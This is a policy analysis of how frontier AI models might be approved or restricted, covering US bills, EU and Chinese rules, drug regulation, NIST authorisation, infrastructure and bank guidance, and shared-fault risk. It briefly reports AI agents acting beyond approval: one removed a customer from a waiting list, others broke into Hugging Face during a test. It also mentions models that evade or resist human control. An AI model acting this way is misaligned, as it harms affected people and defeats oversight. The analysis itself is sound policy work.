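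The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires no approval. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their developers must publish a report on each new model by the day of release. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is awkward for people outside the market, who may bear the risk while the benefits go to customers.

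The bill's blocking power is in section 8. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An order would go through these steps:

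1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and bears the burden of showing adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
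4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and the order normally stays in force in the meantime.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to prove its case, and the restriction would end if officials did nothing. But these safeguards would take effect late in a short dispute. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and a provisional order could have lasted that long before the Secretary had to rule on a hearing. No court could have reviewed the order except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Anthropic would at least have received a statement of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and congressional committees would have received a copy within three days.

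The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out another order like the one in June on those grounds. An official who cited a smaller or more distant danger might still be able to use export law.

Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report of 16 October that the draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Registered evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The draft bars every other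 federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to persuade a judge before it can stop a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary can stop it first and a court reviews the decision later. The difference in speed may be modest, because judges can issue emergency orders within a day or so, but the judge would still need evidence that officials might not have yet. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement after the events of June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so the draft fits that position only if it is strong enough.

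None of the three proposals deals well with common-cause failure. If a faulty update to a model shut down hospitals in ten states, people could die without any weapon, crime or escape from control. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk probably would not cover such a failure, and the NSA would not be looking for it.

Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu's office cites the Hugging Face attack and the danger that AI systems could resist human intervention as reasons for the bill. In May, an advocacy group proposed that the government screen models before release and refuse contracts to developers whose models failed, according to the Miami Herald's *AI labs should pass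 safety review to get US government contracts*. This sanction is milder than a shutdown order because a developer could still sell a failed model to everyone else, including hospitals and utilities.

### Prospects in Congress

A Senate bill in the 118th U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The current bills will also lapse, in early January 2027, unless they are enacted by then. LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *US HB9925*, listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Gottheimer's bill went to the same committee and to the Intelligence Committee. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks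 rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, in which Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours much stronger regulation, thinks an AI bill could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would be harder, requiring 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives. Even if all the Democrats agreed, a bill would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees some signs of support on that scale for kill switches and mandatory incident reporting, but not for rules strong enough to slow the leading companies.

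### European and Chinese law

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on the developers of those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, belongs in this category. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure, as the Lebanese news site Libnanews explains. It must notify the European Commission that it has such a model but doesn't have to wait for permission to release it.

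These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

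Europe has therefore adopted a blocking power, but the developer must show that it assessed and reduced the risks, and the Commission must justify restricting the model. The law also defines systemic risk more broadly than the American proposals' lists of dangers. Its definition includes effects on public health, safety or society that can spread at scale, so a fault that stopped many hospitals at once might qualify. The law has separate rules for AI systems used in critical infrastructure.

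China is closer to prior approval. Its *Interim Measures* for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The measures don't call this a licence, but companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they open a service to the public, as Baidu did with its chatbot Ernie Bot in August 2023, so a service stays closed if the regulator is slow or has doubts.

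A 2024 Chinese technical standard sets unusually specific pass marks. Testers put sample questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a model from passing by refusing nearly everything.

The Chinese test mainly covers forbidden political content, discrimination, and violations of privacy and commercial rights. A model could pass it and still be able to break into a water utility. A column in Observer suggests that China's system may offer the United States "a tested model", while acknowledging that Chinese regulators emphasise content control and social stability. The United States could copy the procedure of requiring a filing before launch and publishing pass marks, but it would have to write different test questions.

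### How drug approval works

The same column compares AI companies to drug laboratories, which may experiment freely but must prove a product safe before pharmacies can sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block experiments on people and must approve a drug before it is sold.

A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trials. The trials may begin after 30 days unless the FDA blocks them. They usually have three phases. In the first, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people to study its safety and dosage. In the second, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects appear. In the third, they typically assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment. Because the assignment is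 random, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the drug.

The company then applies to sell the drug for a specified condition, dose and group of patients. FDA staff examine the data, often inspect the factory, sometimes consult outside experts and weigh the benefits against the risks. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months for a priority drug. If the FDA is not satisfied, it sends the company a letter listing the problems. The drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the decision is late.

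Under a 1938 American statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected or extended the period. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. Her objections kept the drug off the American market until doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug.

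The American AI Security Act would set up something close to the 1938 arrangement, except that the NSA would have at most 60 days, whereas the FDA could extend its 60 days. Kelsey's success shows that a determined reviewer can make such a system work, but it depended heavily on her readiness to keep calling the application incomplete. The Commerce Department would have to specify in its rules whether the NSA could restart the 60 days when a developer handed over too little information. If the NSA could not, a developer might benefit from cooperating slowly.

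### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug application concerns a defined use, although doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. A general model has no single use, and customers may apply the same one to homework, tax returns and the control software of a pumping station. Libnanews points out that users can also give a model new tools after release, so a favourable assessment holds only for the uses and conditions examined. An authority could approve particular uses, but the list would be endless. It could instead check for a few dangerous abilities, as the NSA would. That is more practical, but approval would then be little evidence that the model was reliable enough for a hospital.

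Controlled trials like those used for drugs are also harder to run for AI systems, because attackers who learn how a model's safeguards work can look for ways round them, whereas a disease does not change in response to published trial results. A limited preview resembles an early drug trial, since the developer starts with a small group and widens access if nothing goes wrong. However, developers choose preview partners they trust, so the sample leaves out the malicious users who cause much of the concern.

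Limited releases can also cause harm. Merrell gave thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, while its FDA application was pending, and some patients' babies were born with birth defects. The FDA responded by supervising trials more closely. The same reasoning supports having developers report limited previews and internal deployment of AI systems to an authority.

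A drug also stays the same after approval, apart from changes that the FDA controls, whereas a developer may update a model every few weeks. The FDA's rule for manufacturing changes is worth copying. A major change needs new approval. For many moderate changes, the company notifies the FDA and may distribute the changed drug after 30 days if the agency doesn't object, though some can take effect at once. The company lists minor changes in an annual report. An AI authority could require approval before a model got new powers to act on networks, require notice before retraining, and let the company report small repairs later. It would need an exception for urgent security fixes, which should not have to wait 30 days.

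Even drug approval misses some dangers. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA had approved it, when a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA therefore continues to collect reports of side effects after approval. An AI authority would likewise need a right to incident reports and the power to reverse its decisions.

The comparison with drug approval is strongest on consent. Patients take most drugs on a doctor's advice and bear most of the risk themselves, yet the law still requires approval. A model can harm people who have never used it, so the argument for requiring a public authority's approval seems at least as strong. The harder problem is whether the authority can get good enough evidence to make its approval meaningful.

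### One country's approval and every country's risk

Geoffrey Hinton called for an international authority in an interview with a British newspaper published on 3 November 2026. Libnanews reports that he wants it to work like a drug regulator. Companies would have to provide evidence before release so that the authority could weigh the expected benefits against the possible harm. Hinton worried about failures in electricity, banking and health systems, though he expected AI to bring large benefits.

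The case for an international body is that a national one cannot protect its own country. If Britain refused to approve a model and the United States allowed it, the developer could block British customers, but an American customer's agent could still reach British computers. Thieves could also steal the model's parameters, and a developer that published them would give the model to every country. The country that approves the model gets the jobs and tax revenue but shares the danger with everyone else, so each government has a reason to accept more risk than its neighbours would like.

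Drug regulation is mostly national, so it does not solve this problem. A country that distrusts a foreign regulator can keep a drug out of its own pharmacies. The closest thing to Hinton's proposal is the EU's system, in which the European Medicines Agency assesses many new drugs and the Commission approves them for all member states. That system depends on shared laws and courts, which the United States and China do not have. Each would also be reluctant to let foreigners inspect its best models or delay their release. According to Observer, Chinese officials already suspect that American calls for a slowdown are meant to stop China from catching up.

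Civil aviation has a less demanding arrangement. Each country certifies its own aircraft, other countries generally recognise the certificates, and a United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets standards and audits national regulators. In 2023 Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI. An international body would certify countries' regulation, and members would restrict trade with countries that failed certification. Governments could keep the power to decide on individual models.

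Countries recognise a foreign certificate only while they trust the regulator that issued it. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and many other countries also acted before the American regulator. An airport can turn away an aircraft, but a utility cannot reliably detect and block every foreign agent that tries to connect to it, so countries would need to raise objections before release. A modest first agreement could require governments to warn each other of a planned release and share their testers' findings. This would give operators a chance to prepare, though it would not give any country a veto over another's models.

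### Expertise, capture and political misuse

Critics of a licensing authority doubt that a government could judge frontier models competently. Developers pay far higher salaries than agencies do, and CAISI has a small budget. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but Gottheimer's bill would also make it judge whether models could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, on which other agencies have more expertise. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer says outside testers could not replace a government review because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

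Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks the FRONTIER Act deals with the problem better. It licenses verification organisations to assess the largest developers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law, so the tests can change with the technology. This reduces the government's work, but the Commerce Department would still need experts, because it would have to find every part of an organisation's assessment plan adequate before granting a licence.

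Putting the burden of proof on the developer can also make up for a small staff. When Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide, she was one of only about a dozen doctors who reviewed drug applications at the FDA, and the applicant, Merrell, had far more resources. She did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous, because she could insist on better evidence from the company. An official who can only block a release has to understand the model well enough to prove that it is dangerous. This is a strong argument for prior approval if the authority will be short of staff, although developers would wait longer for decisions.

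A second worry is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Officials may hope for jobs at the companies, and the companies know most about how to write the rules. Anthropic's draft bill shows how early this influence can begin. Licensing can also help large companies by imposing costs that small rivals cannot afford. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, replies that the bill ties its duties to spending on AI research and development, so smaller companies escape most of the paperwork. The bill's verification organisations must show that they are independent of the industry, and lose their licences if they stop being independent.

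Those protections are weakened because each developer would still choose and hire its own verification organisation, which gives the organisations a reason to be lenient. The organisations would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct. The main check on them is therefore the threat of losing their licence, which depends on an agency that the industry may also influence. This risk of capture does not favour the present arrangement, however, because companies already negotiate with officials in private and under fewer rules.

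The third objection is that a president could use the authority to punish a disliked company or reward a favoured one. Some observers suspected this in June, though nobody has proved it. Supporters of a statute reply that the power already exists informally and that law could limit it through written reasons, deadlines and judicial review. The FRONTIER Act has all three, but it gives the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee who could act against the advice of the department's AI security chief. Anthropic's proposal to require a judge's order would protect companies better, but it would also make officials slower to act on a genuine danger when they had only partial evidence.

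If a system needs prior approval, officials can punish a company by doing nothing, which is a good reason for the deadline in the American AI Security Act. A blocking power is harder to abuse in this way because officials have to issue an order that somebody can challenge.

Political misuse can also lead to an approval that the evidence does not support. A government eager to beat China, or one that owned part of a developer, might approve a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can demand a hearing when the Secretary suspends its model, but a hospital or a water company cannot demand one when the Secretary leaves a model on sale. By contrast, American nuclear law lets people who live near a proposed reactor ask for a hearing before the regulator licenses it. A similar right for infrastructure operators would let the authority hear from some of the people it is supposed to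 act for.

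## Infrastructure operators and their regulators decide at the point of use

A hospital that distrusts a model can protect its own patients without waiting for the federal government, by refusing to connect the model to anything important. Supporters of deciding at the point of use want every operator to decide formally whether to connect a model, whatever the developer or a national authority has concluded. They argue that the danger depends largely on what the operator connects the model to, which nobody can learn by examining the model alone.

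Suppose a water utility uses the same model to draft letters in its press office and to set the chlorine dose at its treatment works. An employee reads each letter before sending it, but the pumps respond to the dose setting immediately. An error that would waste five minutes in the press office could make thousands of people ill at the treatment works. Unlike the developer, the utility knows whether a separate alarm would catch a wrong dose, how long the water takes to reach the first house and whether anyone on the night shift can still set the dose by hand.

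Bank regulators reason in a similar way. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that similar models can present different risks at two banks, and that a sound model becomes risky if a bank misuses it. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an example from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A simple rule-based program may be riskier than a sophisticated model if the program can start payments and the model only helps staff draft internal documents.

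Operators, however, have a stake in the decision, because automation can save them money and a bank that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Michael Woodbridge of the accounting firm Grant Thornton said in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) that companies often adopt AI faster than they can put controls in place. This conflict of interest is the main reason to involve the operators' regulators as well.

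### The official who accepts the risk

The US government already decides at the point of use for its own information systems. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), also known as Special Publication 800-37, sets out the procedure:

1. The agency rates the system low, moderate or high, according to the harm that would follow if it leaked data, produced corrupted results or stopped working.
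2. Staff choose and install controls, such as limits on access, activity logs and backups.
3. An assessor tests the controls and reports any weaknesses. If the system is rated moderate or high, NIST requires the assessor to be independent.
4. The staff responsible for the system add a plan for fixing the weaknesses, with dates.
5. A senior official, called the authorising official, studies these documents and either signs an authorisation to operate, often with conditions, or refuses.
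6. Staff monitor the system while it runs, and the official decides whether the authorisation should continue.

The authorising official can delegate the preparation but not the decision or the signature. According to ATO Pathways' *CA-6*, by signing, the official explicitly accepts the remaining risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and "the Nation". If the system fails, investigators know who approved it and what that person had read. OpenAI's account of its decision to release GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, does not name anyone.

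The authorisation covers one system in one setting. An agency that has approved a model for summarising public comments has not approved it for deciding benefit claims. If the system or its setting changes significantly, the official has to reassess the authorisation. The 2018 revision relies more on continuous monitoring than the previous version, according to NIST (2021), so an official can keep an authorisation up to date instead of waiting for the next full review.

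The procedure has limits when the system contains a frontier model. Its controls mainly protect security and privacy. They can establish who may open a patient's file but not whether the model's advice about that patient is sound. The signature can also become a formality, since an official responsible for dozens of systems is unlikely to read every report closely.

Federal agencies must follow the procedure in NIST's *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018), but it is voluntary for everyone else. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs therefore needs a signed authorisation for its information systems, while a private hospital can connect the same model to its records without one. Private operators could adopt the procedure, and their regulators could require it. Finding enough independent assessors would be the hard part, because they are already scarce.

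### Guidance for industrial control systems

Power stations and waterworks use operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The current joint guidance on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published in December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries.

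According to the guidance, operators typically use smaller predictive models close to the equipment, for example to spot a pump that is about to fail. They typically use large language models, such as those behind Claude and GPT, in the business offices, on data exported from the control network. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false information.

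CISA and its partners also tell operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. In their fictional example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before choosing a product, it sets targets, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare enough that staff keep paying attention.

An operator that goes ahead should test the system first on test equipment, then on more realistic equipment that serves no customers, and only then in the live plant. It should send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving the system a permanent way in. A person should stay involved in important decisions, and the plant should return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI performs below a set threshold. Manual control works only if staff still know how to run the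 plant by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills.

The advice applies beyond power and water. The American Hospital Association's *Agencies issue guidance integrating AI operational technology* (2025) recommends it to hospitals for systems such as energy control, ventilation and life safety, where an AI model can endanger patients even if no doctor uses it.

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access to critical systems. It also acknowledges that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support essential work, so some operators are presumably already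 using them for more than the agencies advise.

One of its scenarios shows how a local approval can go wrong. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only on the day it installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. Whoever approved the agent may have judged the original risk correctly, but nobody reviewed its permissions as the company's dependence grew.

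All this advice, including CISA's AI guidance, is voluntary, though an operator that ignores it may breach separate safety or cybersecurity regulations for its sector.

### European rules for safety components

The EU's AI Act makes some of these precautions compulsory. It treats an AI system as "high-risk" if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Safety components, such as systems that monitor water pressure, protect equipment or people. A model that only forecasts next week's electricity demand might fall outside the definition, even if a bad forecast could disrupt supply. The Act lists credit scoring and the sorting of emergency patients separately.

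Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider, normally the company that developed it, must check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, security, record-keeping and human oversight. This check is called a conformity assessment. For critical infrastructure, the provider performs the assessment itself, and no outside body has to approve the result. The operator must then follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. An operator that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

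Under the Act, a utility that buys a general model and turns it into a safety component becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. This fits the argument for deciding at the point of use, since the utility chose the dangerous application. The original developer normally has to supply the necessary information and technical access, but it doesn't have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A utility that ignored those terms would have to assess a model it couldn't properly examine.

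The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. Until then, operators in Europe have to rely on existing sector rules, their contracts and the duties the Act already imposes on developers of general-purpose models. Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already in use on the starting date is generally exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, so systems introduced during the delay can remain exempt after it ends.

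### Bank rules leave out the newest models

American banks have long had rules for checking the mathematical models they use to set prices, grant loans and measure risk. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A bank following it generally validates a model before first use, by examining how the model works and how well it performs. If an urgent need forces the bank to start earlier, it should limit the model's use or monitor the model more closely. Experts who are independent enough to be objective, and influential enough to get changes made, should challenge the model throughout its life. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor.

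However, a footnote in the Federal Reserve document excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore has more detailed guidance for a statistical credit score than for an agent that can move money. The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that banks have to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

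A month later the OCC said in a report that banks might consider using generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions, but warned that methods for validating such systems were still evolving, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, who inspect banks. It sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. The lowest tier covers tools that people fully control and that handle no sensitive data, and the highest covers partly or fully autonomous systems that could seriously affect customers or the bank's finances. Examiners consider whether the bank can reverse an action, what permissions the system has and whether staff can trace its output. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, they also look at whether the bank could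 suspend an AI system, keep records of what it did and continue essential work without it.

The OCC's framework imposes no new requirements, but bank examiners have more influence than CISA's advisers because they can demand documents and act against unsafe practices. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, received their own set of questions and risk tiers in September. The FDIC has since asked for comments on how to change its technology examinations, including how to tell reckless adoption from a properly controlled experiment, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three federal agencies to withdraw recent policies that limit what examiners can enforce. Her objection matters because the case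 for relying on regulators assumes that examiners can make a bank fix the problems they find.

### What operators are allowed to know

An operator knows its plant well but usually knows much less than the developer about the model. The operator can read the published system card and test the version on sale, but it normally can't test a version without safeguards, inspect the training data or read the unredacted risk reports that some of the developer's staff receive. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold code, data and methods from banks, but it still expects a bank to understand a vendor's model, including its design and the data behind it. A bank could do that for a credit-scoring formula but not fully for a frontier model, because even the developer can't explain everything a frontier model does.

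CISA tells operators to use their contracts to get vendors to disclose where a product contains AI and where the model runs, and to warn them if they find that the AI can offer improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should also be able to switch AI features off, and should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. A national electricity company might obtain such terms, but a rural hospital buying a standard product probably could not unless it joined with other hospitals or a regulator set minimum terms for all of them.

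Federal agencies can share the work of assessment. Under an "authorization to use", one agency can accept the documents another produced for a system the government has already authorised, according to excerpts from the NIST procedure published by the software company Rise8. Small utilities could do something similar, with one well-funded team examining a model and each utility checking only its own connections. But if the team missed a fault, every utility that relied on its report would miss it too.

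Executive Order 14409 gives operators some help, mainly with defending their networks. Section 2 gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, make it easier for operators to get cybersecurity tools. Where appropriate, these tools include covered frontier models, whose hacking abilities pass the NSA's threshold. The Federal Register text mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A hospital could use such a model to look for flaws in its own software before an attacker finds them.

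The hospital can't tell from that kind of access whether the model is reliable enough to manage its ventilation. The government's own tests might not help either, because section 3 of the order doesn't provide for sharing the results with operators. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a hospital that asked for access and didn't get it would have no legal claim under the order.

Section 2 also directs the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and other officials. AI companies and infrastructure operators can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws so that participants don't duplicate or disrupt each other's work, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which repairs are most urgent. It would then coordinate the distribution of patches. The hurried patching in November showed why such coordination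 might be useful. The clearinghouse would still have to balance two dangers, because installing a patch at every utility on the same night gives attackers less time to exploit the flaw, but a faulty patch could then stop all the utilities at once.

### Updates after approval

An operator's approval can become outdated even if the operator changes nothing. This would have happened to any operator that had tested Fable 5 before its July update. The NIST procedure would have required the authorising official to consider whether the update was significant, but an official can do that only after learning about it.

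The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The OCC's framework deals with less visible changes, made by vendors a bank already uses. As the National Law Review explains, such a vendor may add AI features, change the model inside a product or introduce agents that work with the bank's systems, all under a contract written for older software. The bank may never have decided to adopt AI in that product.

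Operators can reduce the problem by buying a fixed version of a model and testing its replacement before they switch. Developers commonly sell such versions but eventually retire them, and they may change the classifiers around a model without changing the model itself. A useful contract would therefore cover the whole service, require notice of changes, and let the operator keep the existing service for a stated period, except when a security fix is urgent.

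Operators can also limit the damage from a bad update by installing it at different times. If ten utilities install an update in the first week and the rest wait until those ten report no trouble, a bad update stops ten utilities instead of all of them. No utility wants to go first, so a regulator or an industry body would probably have to set the order.

### Fifty sound approvals and one shared fault

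Suppose fifty utilities each assess an AI system and correctly conclude that it has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year, and each authorising official accepts that risk. The expected number of serious faults across the country is then 50 × 0.01, or 0.5 a year.

That average is the same whether the utilities use fifty unrelated systems or one model with a fault that affects them all, but the chance of a national disaster is very different. The chance that all fifty utilities fail in the same year is 0.01^50, or 10^-100, if the faults are independent, and 1% if the fault is shared.

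The table adds a case between the two, in which a tenth of each utility's risk comes from a shared fault and the rest is its own. The figures are rounded.

| In one year | Independent faults | One-tenth of the risk shared | Entirely shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one utility fails | 39% | 36% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.015% | 0.11% | 1% |
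| Chance that all fifty fail | 10^-100 | 0.1% | 1% |

With a shared fault, the country would usually go decades without an incident, which could persuade everyone that the model was safe. Then all fifty utilities would fail in the same year, probably in the same hour if a bad update was the cause, and none of them could help the others. The middle column shows that even when only a tenth of the risk is shared, the chance of total failure is one in a thousand, which is high for an event that would cut off essential services across a country.

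Each authorising official in this example saw a 1% risk and couldn't tell from local tests which column applied, so none of them made a mistake. Under NIST's procedure, the official accepts risk to the nation, but an official who sees one system can't measure that risk. Fifty sound local approvals can therefore miss a danger that is visible only when somebody looks at all fifty together. The Federal Reserve recognises this problem within a bank, where several models may fail together because they rely on the same assumptions or data. Somebody would also have to check for it across banks, and across hospitals and utilities.

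The developer knows its direct customers, but it may not know which hospitals depend on its models, because contractors such as DXC resell them inside other products. A cloud company may see how much computing a customer uses without knowing what it is for. Regulators can ask every operator in their own sector. According to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times in October, American supervisors were asking banks how they used advanced models and how they could shut down autonomous systems. Supervisors also thought banks' dependence on outside technology companies needed more attention. A bank regulator would still not know if water companies used the same model as the banks. In the United States, CISA works with all these sectors, but it depends heavily on what operators choose to tell it.

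European financial law comes closer to a solution. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. European supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and can then inspect them. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Tata Consultancy Services. It did not include Anthropic or OpenAI, although Tata Consultancy Services is building products on Anthropic's model, Claude. A similar register covering every essential service could show how many operators depended on one model, if it recorded the model inside each product as well as the company selling the product.

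Whoever held the register would also need the power to act on it. In the example, moving half the utilities to a second model that shares no faults with the first would cut the chance that all fifty fail from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The gain would be smaller in practice, because developers train their models on overlapping data using similar methods. A regulator could also require staged updates and regular practice in running the plant by hand. An individual utility has little reason to pay for a less convenient second supplier when most of the benefit goes to the rest of the country.

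### Agents from outside

Approval at the point of use covers the systems an operator installs, but it does little about agents that other people send, such as those that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's test.

The harm can also be small and ordinary. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about an agent that had acted unexpectedly. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that the agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its task, which its user had not explicitly approved and the agent couldn't undo. If the waiting list had been for surgery, the patient removed would have had no say in whether the agent was safe to use. The directorate recommends that a person review and approve what agents do, but that person would normally work for the agent's user, not for the people it affects.

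Banks face many outside agents because customers can give agents access to their accounts. FedScoop reports that members of Congress have warned about agents taking unauthorised actions in those accounts. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that agents instructed to look for risk could set off a run on banks. If a million customers used agents built on one model, and the model misread a rumour about a bank, the agents might all try to withdraw money within minutes. This would be a common-cause failure among the bank's customers, and it could happen even if the bank used no AI itself.

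An operator can limit this exposure by requiring agents to identify themselves, slowing unusual bursts of requests and asking a person to confirm irreversible transactions. These measures work best with agents that follow the rules. An agent that uses a customer's password and imitates a person's browsing may look like the customer, and an agent that breaks in through an unknown flaw bypasses the checks. The operator can then cut the connection and try to trace the agent's user, but its approval procedure could not have prevented the harm already done.

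## No approval before release

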